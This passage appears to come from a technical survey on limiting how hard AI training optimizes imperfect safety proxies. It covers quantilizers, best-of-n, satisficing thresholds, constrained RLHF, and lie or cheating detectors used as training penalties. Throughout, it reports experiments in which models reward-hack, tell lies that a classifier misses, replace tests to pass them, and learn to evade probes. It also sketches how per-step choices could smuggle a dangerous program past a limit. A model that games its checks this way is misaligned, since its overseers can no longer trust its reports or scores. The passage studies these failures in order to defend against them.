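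The proof is short. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of output y, meaning harm that the proxy doesn't count, and let Q(y) be the probability that the quantilizer picks y. Outputs above the cutoff have Q(y) = π_ref(y)/q, outputs exactly at the cutoff have at most that, and the rest have zero. Therefore

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (π_ref(y)/q) · c(y) = E_ref[c]/q.

A quantilizer limits hidden harm even if the team doesn't know what the harm is. If one in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers is a lie that the classifier misses, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 tells such lies at most 1/q = 10 times as often, or 1% of the time. The toy model's hacks reach the 1/q limit because they all score above the cutoff. Best-of-n has a similar guarantee with n in place of 1/q, because the selected answer can't do more harm than all n candidates combined.

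Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal, meaning that they have the highest average proxy score of any policy that meets the cost limit for every possible hidden cost. If a policy makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, it exceeds the limit when all the hidden cost lies in that output. To always meet the limit, a policy must therefore keep each output's probability at or below π_ref(y)/q. A quantilizer maximizes the average proxy score under this cap because it gives the highest-scoring outputs their maximum probability, starting from the best, until the probabilities sum to 1.

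*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the guarantee in terms of the target. If the proxy never underestimates the target and overestimates it by at most k on average under the reference policy, a quantilizer's average target value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

This can help a team choose q. Suppose the reference policy's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The quantilizer's average score is then 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed target is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest at q = √(2k). With k = 0.05, the best q is about 0.32 and the guaranteed target is 0.68, compared with 0.45 for the reference policy. If k is 0.5 or more, no quantilizer has a better guarantee than the reference policy.

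### When the guarantee is too weak

Strong selection can make the guarantee useless. With k = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the target in that example is guaranteed only to be at least about −4. If one in a million of the reference policy's actions is catastrophic, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could take such actions as often as one time in a thousand.

If an agent quantilizes each of T decisions separately, a harmful sequence can become (1/q)^T times as likely, which is 1,024 times for ten decisions with q = 0.5. For example, a trading agent might buy or sell one share each minute, with a coin flip as its reference policy. Quantilizing with q = 0.5 makes no single choice more than twice as likely, but a million choices could encode a dangerous program if another computer records them as bits and runs the file. To keep the original guarantee, the honesty team would have to apply q to whole conversations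 instead of separate replies.

The guarantee also depends on a limit to how far the proxy can underestimate the target. Without one, a few outputs with large hidden benefits can offset severe hidden costs in the reference policy's average, and a quantilizer might select the costly outputs without the beneficial ones. Carey proves that only pure imitation of the reference policy then has any guarantee. A single action's hidden cost can be arbitrarily large, provided the average under the reference policy is small. One comment on the forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* mistakenly claims that the guarantee instead requires an upper limit on each action's hidden cost.

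Experiments give quantilizers mixed support. Carey tested them by training agents to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations on three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that fully optimized the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers outperformed full optimization on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also did much better on the hopping task than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than such agents on the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee for only one of the three tasks, a pinball game, which was one of the two where quantilizers did worse. The guarantee limits the damage a quantilizer can do but doesn't ensure an improvement, and these agents only approximated true quantilizers.

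### The objection about bits

One critic argued that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a few bits of choice. A random strategy matches a given n-bit strategy with a probability of roughly 2^(−n), so a quantilizer with q near 2^(−n) does about as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimizer with about n bits can do as well as the quantilizer by picking from a fixed list of pseudorandom strategies. The critic concluded that quantilizers fail, because MIRI's researchers had already found restrictions on an AI's output unsatisfactory.

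The reply was that a quantilizer's performance depends on its reference distribution. Almost all random movements of a coffee-making robot are useless twitching, so a quantilizer over random movements needs an extremely small q to be useful. If people steering the robot by joystick succeed half the time, a quantilizer over imitations of those people can beat their average with q = 0.25, which is two bits of selection. The person who replied granted that this is equivalent to a superintelligence passing two bits to an imitator of humans.

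The equivalence seems right, but it doesn't mean quantilizers fail. Two bits of selection among human-like actions can make a rare harm at most four times as common, while twenty bits can make it up to about a million times as common. The objection is therefore strong for tasks people almost never accomplish and weak for tasks they often do.

A more practical objection is the amount of compute required. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a buildable design, but an approximate one is easy to build by sampling from a language model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that this adds little optimization for the compute it uses. Ten bits of optimization take about 1,000 samples, and twenty take about a million. The post says a larger model would probably give the same improvement with less compute.

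One reply suggested training a second model on the selected answers to avoid the extra sampling. That would reintroduce training, and Taylor's guarantee doesn't cover the second model's outputs. The same reply argued that the safety of the reference distribution matters more than the choice of q. This is important for the honesty team, whose reference policy already denies incidents 40% of the time.

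### Choosing n from a sample of target scores

These guarantees don't tell the team which n is best. HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates it from a one-time sample of outputs that have both proxy and target scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and finds the n at which the average target stops rising:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, over u from 0 to 1,

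where r(u) is the target at rank u. The left side is the derivative of best-of-n's average target with respect to n. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune keeps n fixed and tunes λ in the same way, using ranks instead of raw scores.

HedgeTune assumes that the target has at most one peak, which isn't true of every proxy. The team can check this with the same sample. Among M scored answers to a prompt, best-of-n has probability (i/M)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/M)ⁿ of picking the one with the ith-lowest proxy score. Weighting the target scores by these probabilities gives the average target for any n, so the team can average the results across prompts and plot the whole curve.

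The sample must be large enough to include the failures. A sample of 200 outputs from the toy model will usually contain no hacks, and the estimated curve would then keep rising with n. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting target scores from a language model judge or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. For the honesty team, the target scores would come from the held-out judge. If that judge misses the same lies as the classifier, the chosen n will be too high. The team would also have to repeat the calibration after changing the model, the classifier or the kinds of questions. Choosing among whole training recipes adds further optimization pressure, which a cap on n doesn't limit.

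Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy they had reversed for its top-scoring answers. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on preferences from a larger reward model, which also served as the target, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning n or λ kept performance at its peak when reward hacking appeared. If the proxy conflicted with the target throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

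They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a new n for each prompt, equal to 1 plus a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The chosen candidate's rank u, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), has density (μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1)). Ordinary best-of-n jumps from zero KL divergence at n = 1 to 0.19 nats at n = 2, while Best-of-Poisson can reach any level in between by changing μ. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for the same average rank.

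Khalaf and colleagues conclude that Best-of-Poisson approximates KL-penalized training without changing the model's weights. The approximation holds only if the training reward is evenly distributed, as ranks are. On the toy model's raw scores, Best-of-Poisson does much better than KL-penalized training.

### Adding noise to the choice

Adding random noise to each proxy score can limit the harm when a team uses too many candidates. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds this noise before picking the highest score, partly to protect the private data behind a reward model. When the noise follows a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, this method is exactly soft best-of-n with λ = 1/σ.

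They prove a limit on the hacking gap, the average amount by which the proxy overestimates the selected output. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the gap levels off at s²/σ as n grows. When the errors are also independent of the target, this follows because reweighting by e^(U/σ) shifts the average of a normal error by exactly s²/σ. Under ordinary best-of-n, the gap grows slowly but without limit, roughly like s · √(2 ln n) if the outputs differ only in their errors.

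A bounded gap can still be large. For the toy model's ordinary outputs, s is 1, so noise with σ = 1 would limit the gap to 1. With hacks included, the errors aren't normal, and the gap levels off at about 7.

Jain and colleagues tested noisy selection with four reward models on three sets of mathematics and science questions, choosing among 4,096 candidates. Noisy selection did better than ordinary best-of-n in five of the twelve combinations of reward model and question set, and worse in seven. But ordinary best-of-n was less accurate than no selection in four combinations, by up to 12.7%, and noisy selection never was. Adding noise therefore gives up some of the benefit of good proxies to avoid large losses from bad ones. A smaller, well-chosen n might have avoided those losses too.

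### Selecting robot actions

Selection can also favour unsafe physical actions that the proxy scores as safe. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the system carried out the one with the highest score. The researchers added errors to the simulator, such as 10-centimetre noise in predicted object positions, and used an accurate copy of the simulator as the target.

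Across 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 helped on average, even with the faulty simulators. The share of attempts that the robot completed safely rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and violations of safety constraints fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, safe completion reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. In some groups of tasks, more candidates led to worse results. On the hardest tasks near people, for example, going from 30 candidates to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups because they showed more reward hacking, and each rate for the hardest tasks near people comes from only 50 attempts.

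The best evidence comes from comparing choices at the same decisions. From the actions that the simulator predicted to be safe, the researchers took the one with the most predicted progress. The chosen action was actually unsafe at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. A stricter safety filter based on the same predictions can't catch these actions, because the simulator already rates them as safe.

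Soft best-of-n helped modestly. With 75 candidates and a simulated arm that responded too strongly, it raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and reduced violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. It helped about as much when the arm responded too weakly, and less with noisy positions. These results are from the best of four settings. Each rate is based on 600 attempts, so a gain of four points is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the attempts are independent. The best setting also differed between types of error, so a team that doesn't know how its proxy fails wouldn't know which setting to use.

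Another approach is to give the selector information that the proxy's score doesn't contain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a predictor to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The method lowers an answer's score when the match is poor, which indicates that the answer is unfamiliar. On school-level math problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the cautious version kept improving. The method would protect the honesty team less, because the kinds of lies that the reference policy often produces would look familiar and keep their high scores.

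## Aiming for a threshold instead of a maximum

Instead of capping the number of candidates, the honesty team could decide what classifier score is good enough and stop rewarding higher scores once an answer reaches it. The economist Herbert Simon described this way of choosing in 1956 and called it satisficing. For example, someone looking for an apartment sets an aspiration level, such as an acceptable rent and commute, and takes the first apartment that meets it without searching the whole city for the best one.

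The team could implement this idea in three ways. Let U be the safety proxy's score, H a usefulness score, and τ the threshold.

- An acceptance rule draws outputs from the reference policy until one has U ≥ τ.
- A safety constraint maximizes E[H] − β · KL subject to E[U] ≥ τ.
- A capped reward maximizes E[H + w · min(U, τ)] − β · KL, where w is a fixed weight.

### Accepting any output above the threshold

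An acceptance rule doesn't account for usefulness, so the outputs that pass keep the same probabilities relative to each other as under the reference policy. In the toy model, the results depend heavily on the threshold.

| Threshold | Outputs that pass | Average draws needed | Hacks among accepted outputs | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0% | 13 | 1.3% | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 56 | 5.6% | 1.38 |
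| 4 | 0.33% | 300 | 30% | 0.05 |

The best threshold is about 2.8, where the average target is 1.40. A quantilizer's best result is the same, because on a single prompt both methods pick at random from a top fraction of outputs. Without the hacks, the three averages would be 1.32, 1.75 and 2.21. Kwa and colleagues suggest the rule as a model of a satisficing agent. They prove that without the hacks, the average target grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided that the error is independent and has a very light tail and the target has no upper limit.

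A fixed threshold selects more strongly on hard prompts, where good answers are rarer, while a fixed fraction selects equally strongly on every prompt. Suppose that on a hard prompt the ordinary outputs are 2 points worse on the target, and so score 2 points lower, while the hacks still score 8. With a threshold of 3, about 83% of accepted outputs are now hacks. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1.8% would still return hacks only 5.6% of the time.

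Limiting the number of draws removes most of this danger. If the system stops after 200 draws and passes the prompt to a person, it still answers 97% of ordinary prompts but only 21% of the hard ones.

### Requiring a minimum safety score

A safety constraint suits a team that wants the most useful model it can get among those that are safe enough. To enforce the constraint, the training algorithm adds a term to the objective:

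E[H] + λ · (E[U] − τ) − β · KL.

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the current weight on safety. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (τ − E[U])),

where η is a small step size. While the average safety score is below τ, λ rises and safety counts for more. When the score is above τ, λ falls, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this lets training return to the main reward. If the policy meets the constraint with room to spare, λ goes to zero and safety has no further influence.

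Suppose the honesty team's reference policy reports incidents 60% of the time and denies them the other 40%, and users rate denials one point more useful. With β = 1 and no constraint, optimizing usefulness lowers honesty to 36%. If the team requires 90% honesty and can measure it perfectly, λ settles at about 2.8. If the team requires only 30%, the unconstrained policy already meets the requirement, so λ is zero.

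A fixed weight can't always replace a constraint. Without a KL penalty, the best policy in this example always denies incidents when λ is below 1 and always reports them when λ is above 1, so no fixed weight singles out a policy that is honest 90% of the time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the desired policy. Its solution is to give the policy the changing multipliers as an input. A KL penalty solves this problem in the honesty example, because each λ then has a single best policy.

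Training can still oscillate. The standard proof applies to the average of the policies produced during training, but developers deploy the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap for language models trained to meet minimum scores on secondary objectives.

### Capping the safety reward

A capped reward is easier to implement than a constraint because its weight w never changes, but it doesn't guarantee that the model reaches the threshold. If a lie adds more in usefulness than it takes away in capped safety reward, training will favour the lie. With a constraint, λ would increase in response.

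The simplest capped reward is pass or fail. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a response gets a reward of 1 if it meets requirements for format, length and diversity, and 0 if it fails any of them. Extra diversity can't make up for poor formatting, and exceeding a requirement adds no reward. But a near miss gets the same reward as a complete failure, whereas min(U, τ) still rewards progress below the threshold.

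The team should cap each output's score rather than the average. If only the average has to reach 3, a policy can do so by scoring 3,000 on one output in a thousand and zero on the rest. Kwa and colleagues warn that when errors are heavy-tailed, training with a bounded function of the average score and a KL penalty leads to policies about as good as the reference policy, because rare extreme scores can earn nearly all the available reward at almost no KL divergence. A constraint on E[U] has the same problem, so the team could instead require that a certain share of outputs score above τ. Clipping scores also made the KL-penalized optimum much better in the toy model.

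### Thresholds where proxies stop tracking the target

An early method for language models set thresholds at the scores where further optimization had begun to do harm. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy compared the wording of the model's reply with that of a human reply, and the other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and diversity stood in for the target.

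Optimizing either proxy alone made the target rise and then fall. The proxy score where the target peaks is called the proxy point. A surface fitted to the results for both proxies together peaked at a different pair of scores, because the two proxies are correlated. Thresholds from this surface worked better than thresholds found one proxy at a time, so a team with several proxies should set the thresholds jointly.

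Two versions of the method kept the model as close as possible to the original while meeting the thresholds. One required each proxy to be at or above its proxy point, and the other required it to stay exactly at that point. Both beat ordinary training on a weighted sum with a KL penalty. The exact version was slightly better by the end, perhaps because the intent score climbed past its proxy point in the version with minimum scores. Holding a score in place requires a multiplier that can go negative, so that training pushes the score back down. Another version maximized the proxies but capped them at their proxy points. It did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

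They then moved the thresholds by 10% in each direction. Lower thresholds sped up early progress but gave a worse final result. Higher ones made training ignore the KL term and push the proxies past the point where they were useful, which also worsened the final result.

Finding proxy points took several training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length. It performed well, but it may have started near a good answer because the range of workable thresholds in this task was small. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the constrained method to a single learned reward model and finds the proxy point with a gold model. All these methods need some access to the target, so relying on a held-out judge that misses lies would result in too high a threshold.

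### Where the share of safe answers levels off

Two later systems chose as their threshold the score above which answers were mostly safe. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) introduced SITAlign, which applies a safety constraint while a model writes, without changing the model's weights. For each new token, SITAlign samples continuations of ten likely candidates to estimate how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be. It then calculates the constraint's multipliers with an approximate formula, because solving for them exactly at every token would take too long.

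To choose the threshold, they sampled 20 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores ran from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal bins and asked GPT-4 which answers in each bin were harmless. More than 90% of the answers scoring above −12 were harmless, so they set the threshold at −12.

With this threshold, SITAlign improved its win-or-tie rate on helpfulness by 22.3% over a method that maximizes a weighted mix of both scores, but the weighted mix did better on harmlessness. SITAlign only had to win or tie half of its harmlessness comparisons with the baseline model, so part of its advantage comes from accepting a lower standard of harmlessness. Raising the threshold made answers less helpful, while harmlessness rose slightly and then levelled off.

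*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) presents SafeThink, which checks each step of a model's reasoning against a safety threshold. Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier, scores the reasoning so far from −1 to 1. If the score is at least 0, SafeThink accepts the step. Otherwise it rejects the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", and samples again.

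They checked this threshold on 500 prompts designed to get harmful answers, with 20 responses to each. The share that GPT-4 judged safe rose steeply as scores approached 0 and levelled off at about 90% above 0. They also ran the whole system with thresholds of −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. Safety improved most as the threshold rose from −0.3 to 0 and changed little after that. At 0.3, unnecessary interventions lowered one model's accuracy on visual mathematics problems from 65.0% to 61.4% and another's from 64.7% to 60.5%.

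SafeThink reduced the success rate of attacks from 69.1% to 5.7% on one model and from 63.3% to 5.7% on another, with almost no loss of mathematical accuracy. Replacing Llama-Guard-3 with a different classifier gave similar results. Selection alone would not have worked, because even the best of 20 unsteered candidates for the next step stayed below the threshold. Once the system had inserted the phrase, two candidates were enough. When a reference policy almost never reaches the threshold, changing what the model is likely to write can help far more than drawing more samples.

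The two plateaus support the case against maximizing, since a higher score brought little extra safety among answers these models already gave. But GPT-4 still judged about one in ten answers above SafeThink's threshold unsafe, so the plateaus don't show that 90% is safe enough, though some of those judgments may be mistakes. The plateaus also come from models that weren't trained to reach the threshold. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

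### A threshold is still a target

There is good reason to doubt that a threshold alone keeps a model from exploiting the proxy's errors. A model optimized for usefulness must still meet the threshold, and exploiting those errors may be the easiest way to do so.

The team in the earlier example, which requires 90% honesty from a model whose users prefer denials, now uses the imperfect classifier from the KL example, which passes every honest answer and a tenth of the lies. Before training, 4% of all answers are lies that the classifier passes. The table shows the best policy that meets the constraint as β falls and optimization for usefulness gets stronger.

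| β | Answers that pass | Honest answers | Undetected lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 76% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 19% | 71% |

The pass rate is the same in every row. At β = 0.5 the model is no more honest than before training, and at β = 0.25 it mostly tells lies that the classifier misses. The team never optimized the classifier's score beyond 90%. The damage came from optimizing usefulness among answers that the classifier can't tell apart.

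Random choice among acceptable answers removes this pressure. An acceptance rule would keep undetected lies at about 6% of accepted answers. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) defend random choice in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, arguing that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That argument depends on how common harmful actions are among the acceptable ones. Random choice also gives up the gain in usefulness, so a team may prefer light optimization with a high β.

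A safety margin, a threshold set higher than the team needs, protects against noise but not against this kind of error. Requiring a 99% pass rate at β = 0.5 would raise honesty only from 60% to 66%, and undetected lies from 30% to 33%. A margin can also make things worse. In the toy model, an ordinary output with a score of 2 has an expected target value of 1, and one with a score of about 4.3 has a 95% chance of a target value of at least 1. But almost half of all outputs that score above 4.3 are hacks.

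When hacks score unusually high, an upper limit helps more. Accepting only toy-model outputs that score between 3 and 6 excludes every hack and gives an average target of 1.75, compared with 1.38 for a threshold of 3 alone. But the team would have to know roughly how high good answers score, and a hack that scored 5 would still get through.

Even with these measures, people need to check a sample of passing answers again after training. At β = 0.5, a third of the passing answers are lies, up from 6% before training, even though the pass rate is exactly what the team asked for.

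### Agents that aim for a set level

A more general worry about satisficing is that a planning agent told to reach at least a certain level might take extreme measures to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%. It would then be maximizing that probability. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works on agents that avoid this by aiming for a range. In a design by Dima and colleagues, including Heitzig, the user specifies which expected totals are acceptable on one or more measures. For example, the user might ask the agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

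With a single measure, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach after each possible action, then picks an action freely. If that action would take the expected total above the acceptable range, the agent chooses randomly between it and another action that would take the total below the range. Suppose the agent aims for a total of 5, its free choice leads to 7 and the other action leads to 2. It takes the free choice with probability 0.6, since 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5. After each step, it works out a new range for what remains. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always meets a feasible goal in expectation.

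The goal can also be a minimum, as for an ordinary satisficer. But the target range shrinks as the agent proceeds, and its upper end can drop below the highest total still possible, so the agent avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. Users can also set a minimum probability below 100% for a desirable event, so that the agent has no reason to make the event nearly certain.

Because many actions fit the goal, the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. It could avoid states from which a malfunction would make the environment very unpredictable, or stay close to a policy learned from people. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimizing even these criteria, and propose choosing at random, with safer actions more likely to be picked.

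An agent can achieve an acceptable average by alternating between extremes, so Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low. A larger obstacle is that their planner needs a finite model of the environment with known probabilities, which nobody has for a language model talking to staff. Their experiments with learning instead of planning are preliminary and cover only the case of a single measure. If the measure is wrong, the agent can also reach its target range in a harmful way. The upper limit is the most usable part for the honesty team, because a classifier score well above what honest answers normally get is a reason to look closer rather than a sign of success.

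### Choosing and revising a threshold

If no available option can meet the threshold, a rule that aims for it can keep choosing worse options. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a rule for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown success rates. The rule scores each option by multiplying its share of past choices by the difference between its average reward and the threshold, called the aspiration level. If two options succeed 60% and 50% of the time and the aspiration level is 55%, the rule settles on the better one. If the level is 90%, the rule continues to choose the worse option about 43% of the time. In the paper's simulations, adjusting an unattainable level based on the evidence reduced the loss.

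For the honesty team, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Decide what honesty rate the system needs, based on the harm a lie could do and not on what the classifier's scores make easy.
2. Score several thousand reference answers on the classifier and the held-out measure, and sort them into bins by classifier score. Start with the lowest score at which the held-out measure levels off, and read the highest-scoring answers to look for hacks.
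3. Check how often the reference policy reaches that score on easy and hard questions separately. If it rarely does, improve the model first, for example with honest demonstrations.
4. Use an acceptance rule if the existing answers are useful enough. Use a constraint if training has to improve usefulness, and limit how hard it does so.
5. Try at least one lower and one higher threshold, and compare honesty and usefulness on the held-out measure.
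6. After training, sort the new model's answers into the same bins. If answers just above the threshold are now less honest than the reference policy's were, the classifier's score no longer means what it did, and a higher threshold won't restore it.

When the model can't reach the threshold, lowering the threshold may be the wrong choice for a safety property. If the honesty rate from the first step is a real requirement, the team should keep that requirement and send the questions the model can't answer acceptably to a person. If the team does revise the threshold, it should test the result on new questions.

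## Giving a lie or cheating detector limited weight in training

Several groups have trained language models with real lie or cheating detectors, varied the detector's influence, and checked the results against trusted labels or a separate judge. The outcomes depended on the detector's weight and on whether training could exploit the detector's errors.

### A lie detector that helps label the data

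Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions like the finance chief's, each with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the notes in the prompt. They trained a simple lie detector on 5% of the examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They then used the detector's outputs to help decide which answer in each remaining pair to label as preferred. Under the reward scheme described earlier (2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth, −1 for a detected lie), the simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The same formula gives about 12% for preferring a detected lie to the truth, although Cundy and Gleave report 5%.

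They trained policies on these labels with two algorithms. With GRPO, the policy wrote its own answers, and a reward model trained on the labels scored them. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy learned only from the fixed pairs.

When the detector caught 95% of the lies in the dataset, GRPO produced a policy that lied in 8% of its answers. When the detector caught less than about 70% of them, the policy lied more than 85% of the time. A lie with a 70% chance of detection earns 2 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.1 points on average, while the truth earns 1, so the policy must have moved towards lies that the detector was much less likely to catch than the ones in the dataset.

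DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, 15% of the policy's answers were deceptive, even though the labels favoured the lie in about 23% of pairs. The policy seems to have learned roughly how often raters preferred lies, but not which lies escape detection. Training on fixed pairs is therefore another way to limit optimization pressure, though Cundy and Gleave note that methods like GRPO usually perform better.

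The KL penalty mattered most with a mediocre detector. At a detection rate near 70%, raising the penalty's coefficient β drove deception towards zero, while with β below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a detection rate near 90%, β mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave got from the lower rate to the higher one just by lowering the detector's decision threshold. This raised false alarms from about 0.1% to 1% of truthful answers, a small increase for a team worried about lies.

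It isn't obvious why the higher detection rate helped so much. Suppose the reference policy tells the truth 75% of the time. An undetected lie earns one point more than the truth, so the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of an undetected lie against the truth by e^(1/β). At 70% detection, undetected lies make up 7.5% of the reference policy's answers, and the optimized policy tells the truth more often than it lies undetected only if β exceeds 1/ln 10, or 0.43. At 90% detection, they make up 2.5%, and the β threshold falls only to 1/ln 30, or 0.29. These values depend on the scale of the reward, but they suggest that a perfect optimizer would gain little from the better detector.

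Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that the data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to favour them. Consistent with this, a stronger reward model, which learned from the true rewards, generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. More capable models may learn from fewer examples and so need better detectors than the models in this study. But detectors that read activations also improve with model size, and Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend in deception across models from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

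### How large a penalty has to be

Wong and colleagues put monitors directly into the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three settings, with ten random seeds per condition. In programming, the model could cheat by replacing the tests. In a medical chat, it got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. When writing short biographies, it could raise its score by inventing details. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, and the other was a larger language model that judged the answers.

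In the main programming experiment, a flagged answer lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned. Most runs still ended in cheating, and simple arithmetic explains much of the failure. Let G be the number of points by which a cheating answer beats an honest attempt on average. If the monitor flags a share d of cheating answers and a share f of honest ones, and each flag costs w points, honest attempts pay better only when

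w > G / (d − f).

A successful cheat earned 3.5 points. Around the time cheating began to rise sharply, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and averaged 1.55 points, so G was about 1.95. The table shows the formula's results for the two real monitors and for two simulated ones, which Wong and colleagues made by flipping correct labels at random.

| Monitor | Cheats flagged | Honest answers flagged | Smallest penalty that makes honesty pay |
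|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Language model judge | 67% | 3.5% | 3.1 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.9 |

With a penalty of 3, cheating brought a net gain in reward under the probe and roughly no net change under the judge, before the model had learned any evasion. This fits the order of events in the probe runs, where cheating first spread through errors the probe already made, and the probe's readings of the model's activations became less reliable only later.

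The formula doesn't account for whether a detector's errors follow a pattern that a model can learn. In the table, the probe and the 70% simulated monitor need almost the same penalty, yet the simulated monitors at 70% and 90% suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. The simulated monitors' errors are random, so they have no such pattern. A real detector misses some kinds of cheating more than others, so training can lower d over time.

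*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar minimum when training Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The model earned 1 point for passing the visible tests and lost λ times the detector's score, which ran from 0 to 1. If λ is below 1, even a cheating solution that gets the maximum score earns more than an honest failure. The paper compared two detectors: a monitor that reads the model's activations while it writes code, and a probe that reads them after an added question about whether the model responded truthfully. The table gives the share of passing solutions that cheated.

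| Penalty weight λ | Monitor during code writing | Probe after the added question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% |
| 10 | 3–5% | 4% |

Without a penalty, the share was 82–85% in these set-ups. The runs at λ = 2 used a different training variant from those at 0.5 and 1, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop. With λ at 2 or 10, honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. Many of these were wrong, since only 16–17% of attempts were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests, up from 3–6% without a penalty.

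At λ = 1, the two detectors' results diverged with longer training. Cheating fell to zero with the first but made up 51% of passing solutions with the second. Jiang and colleagues also lowered β, presumably the KL coefficient, from 0.1 to 0.0001 at λ = 10, and cheating stayed at 2% to 3%. As in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a good detector made the KL penalty less important. However, the prompts used to produce the detectors' training data told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, so these cheats may have been more blatant than those in ordinary training.

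### Graded penalties, fixed penalties and dropped answers

Developers can use a monitor's score in training in several ways. A graded penalty lowers each answer's reward in proportion to its score, while a thresholded penalty subtracts the same amount from every answer that scores above a cutoff. Developers can also drop flagged answers from the training update, so they are neither rewarded nor punished. Wong and colleagues compared all three methods in the programming setting, and tried penalties of half, one and two times the reward for a correct solution.

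Half-weight penalties, worth 1.5 points, failed to stop the cheating. The formula predicts this, since even a monitor that is 90% accurate needs a penalty of 2.4 points. The larger the monitor's share of the reward early in training, the fewer runs ended in cheating (a correlation of −0.65). A larger share was also correlated with more distortion of the probe's readings, but more weakly.

Heavy graded penalties caused a different failure. At double weight, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning the model almost stopped solving problems and gave worthless answers that received low monitor scores. Degeneration was otherwise rare, with 12 cases in total across the paper's 670 training runs.

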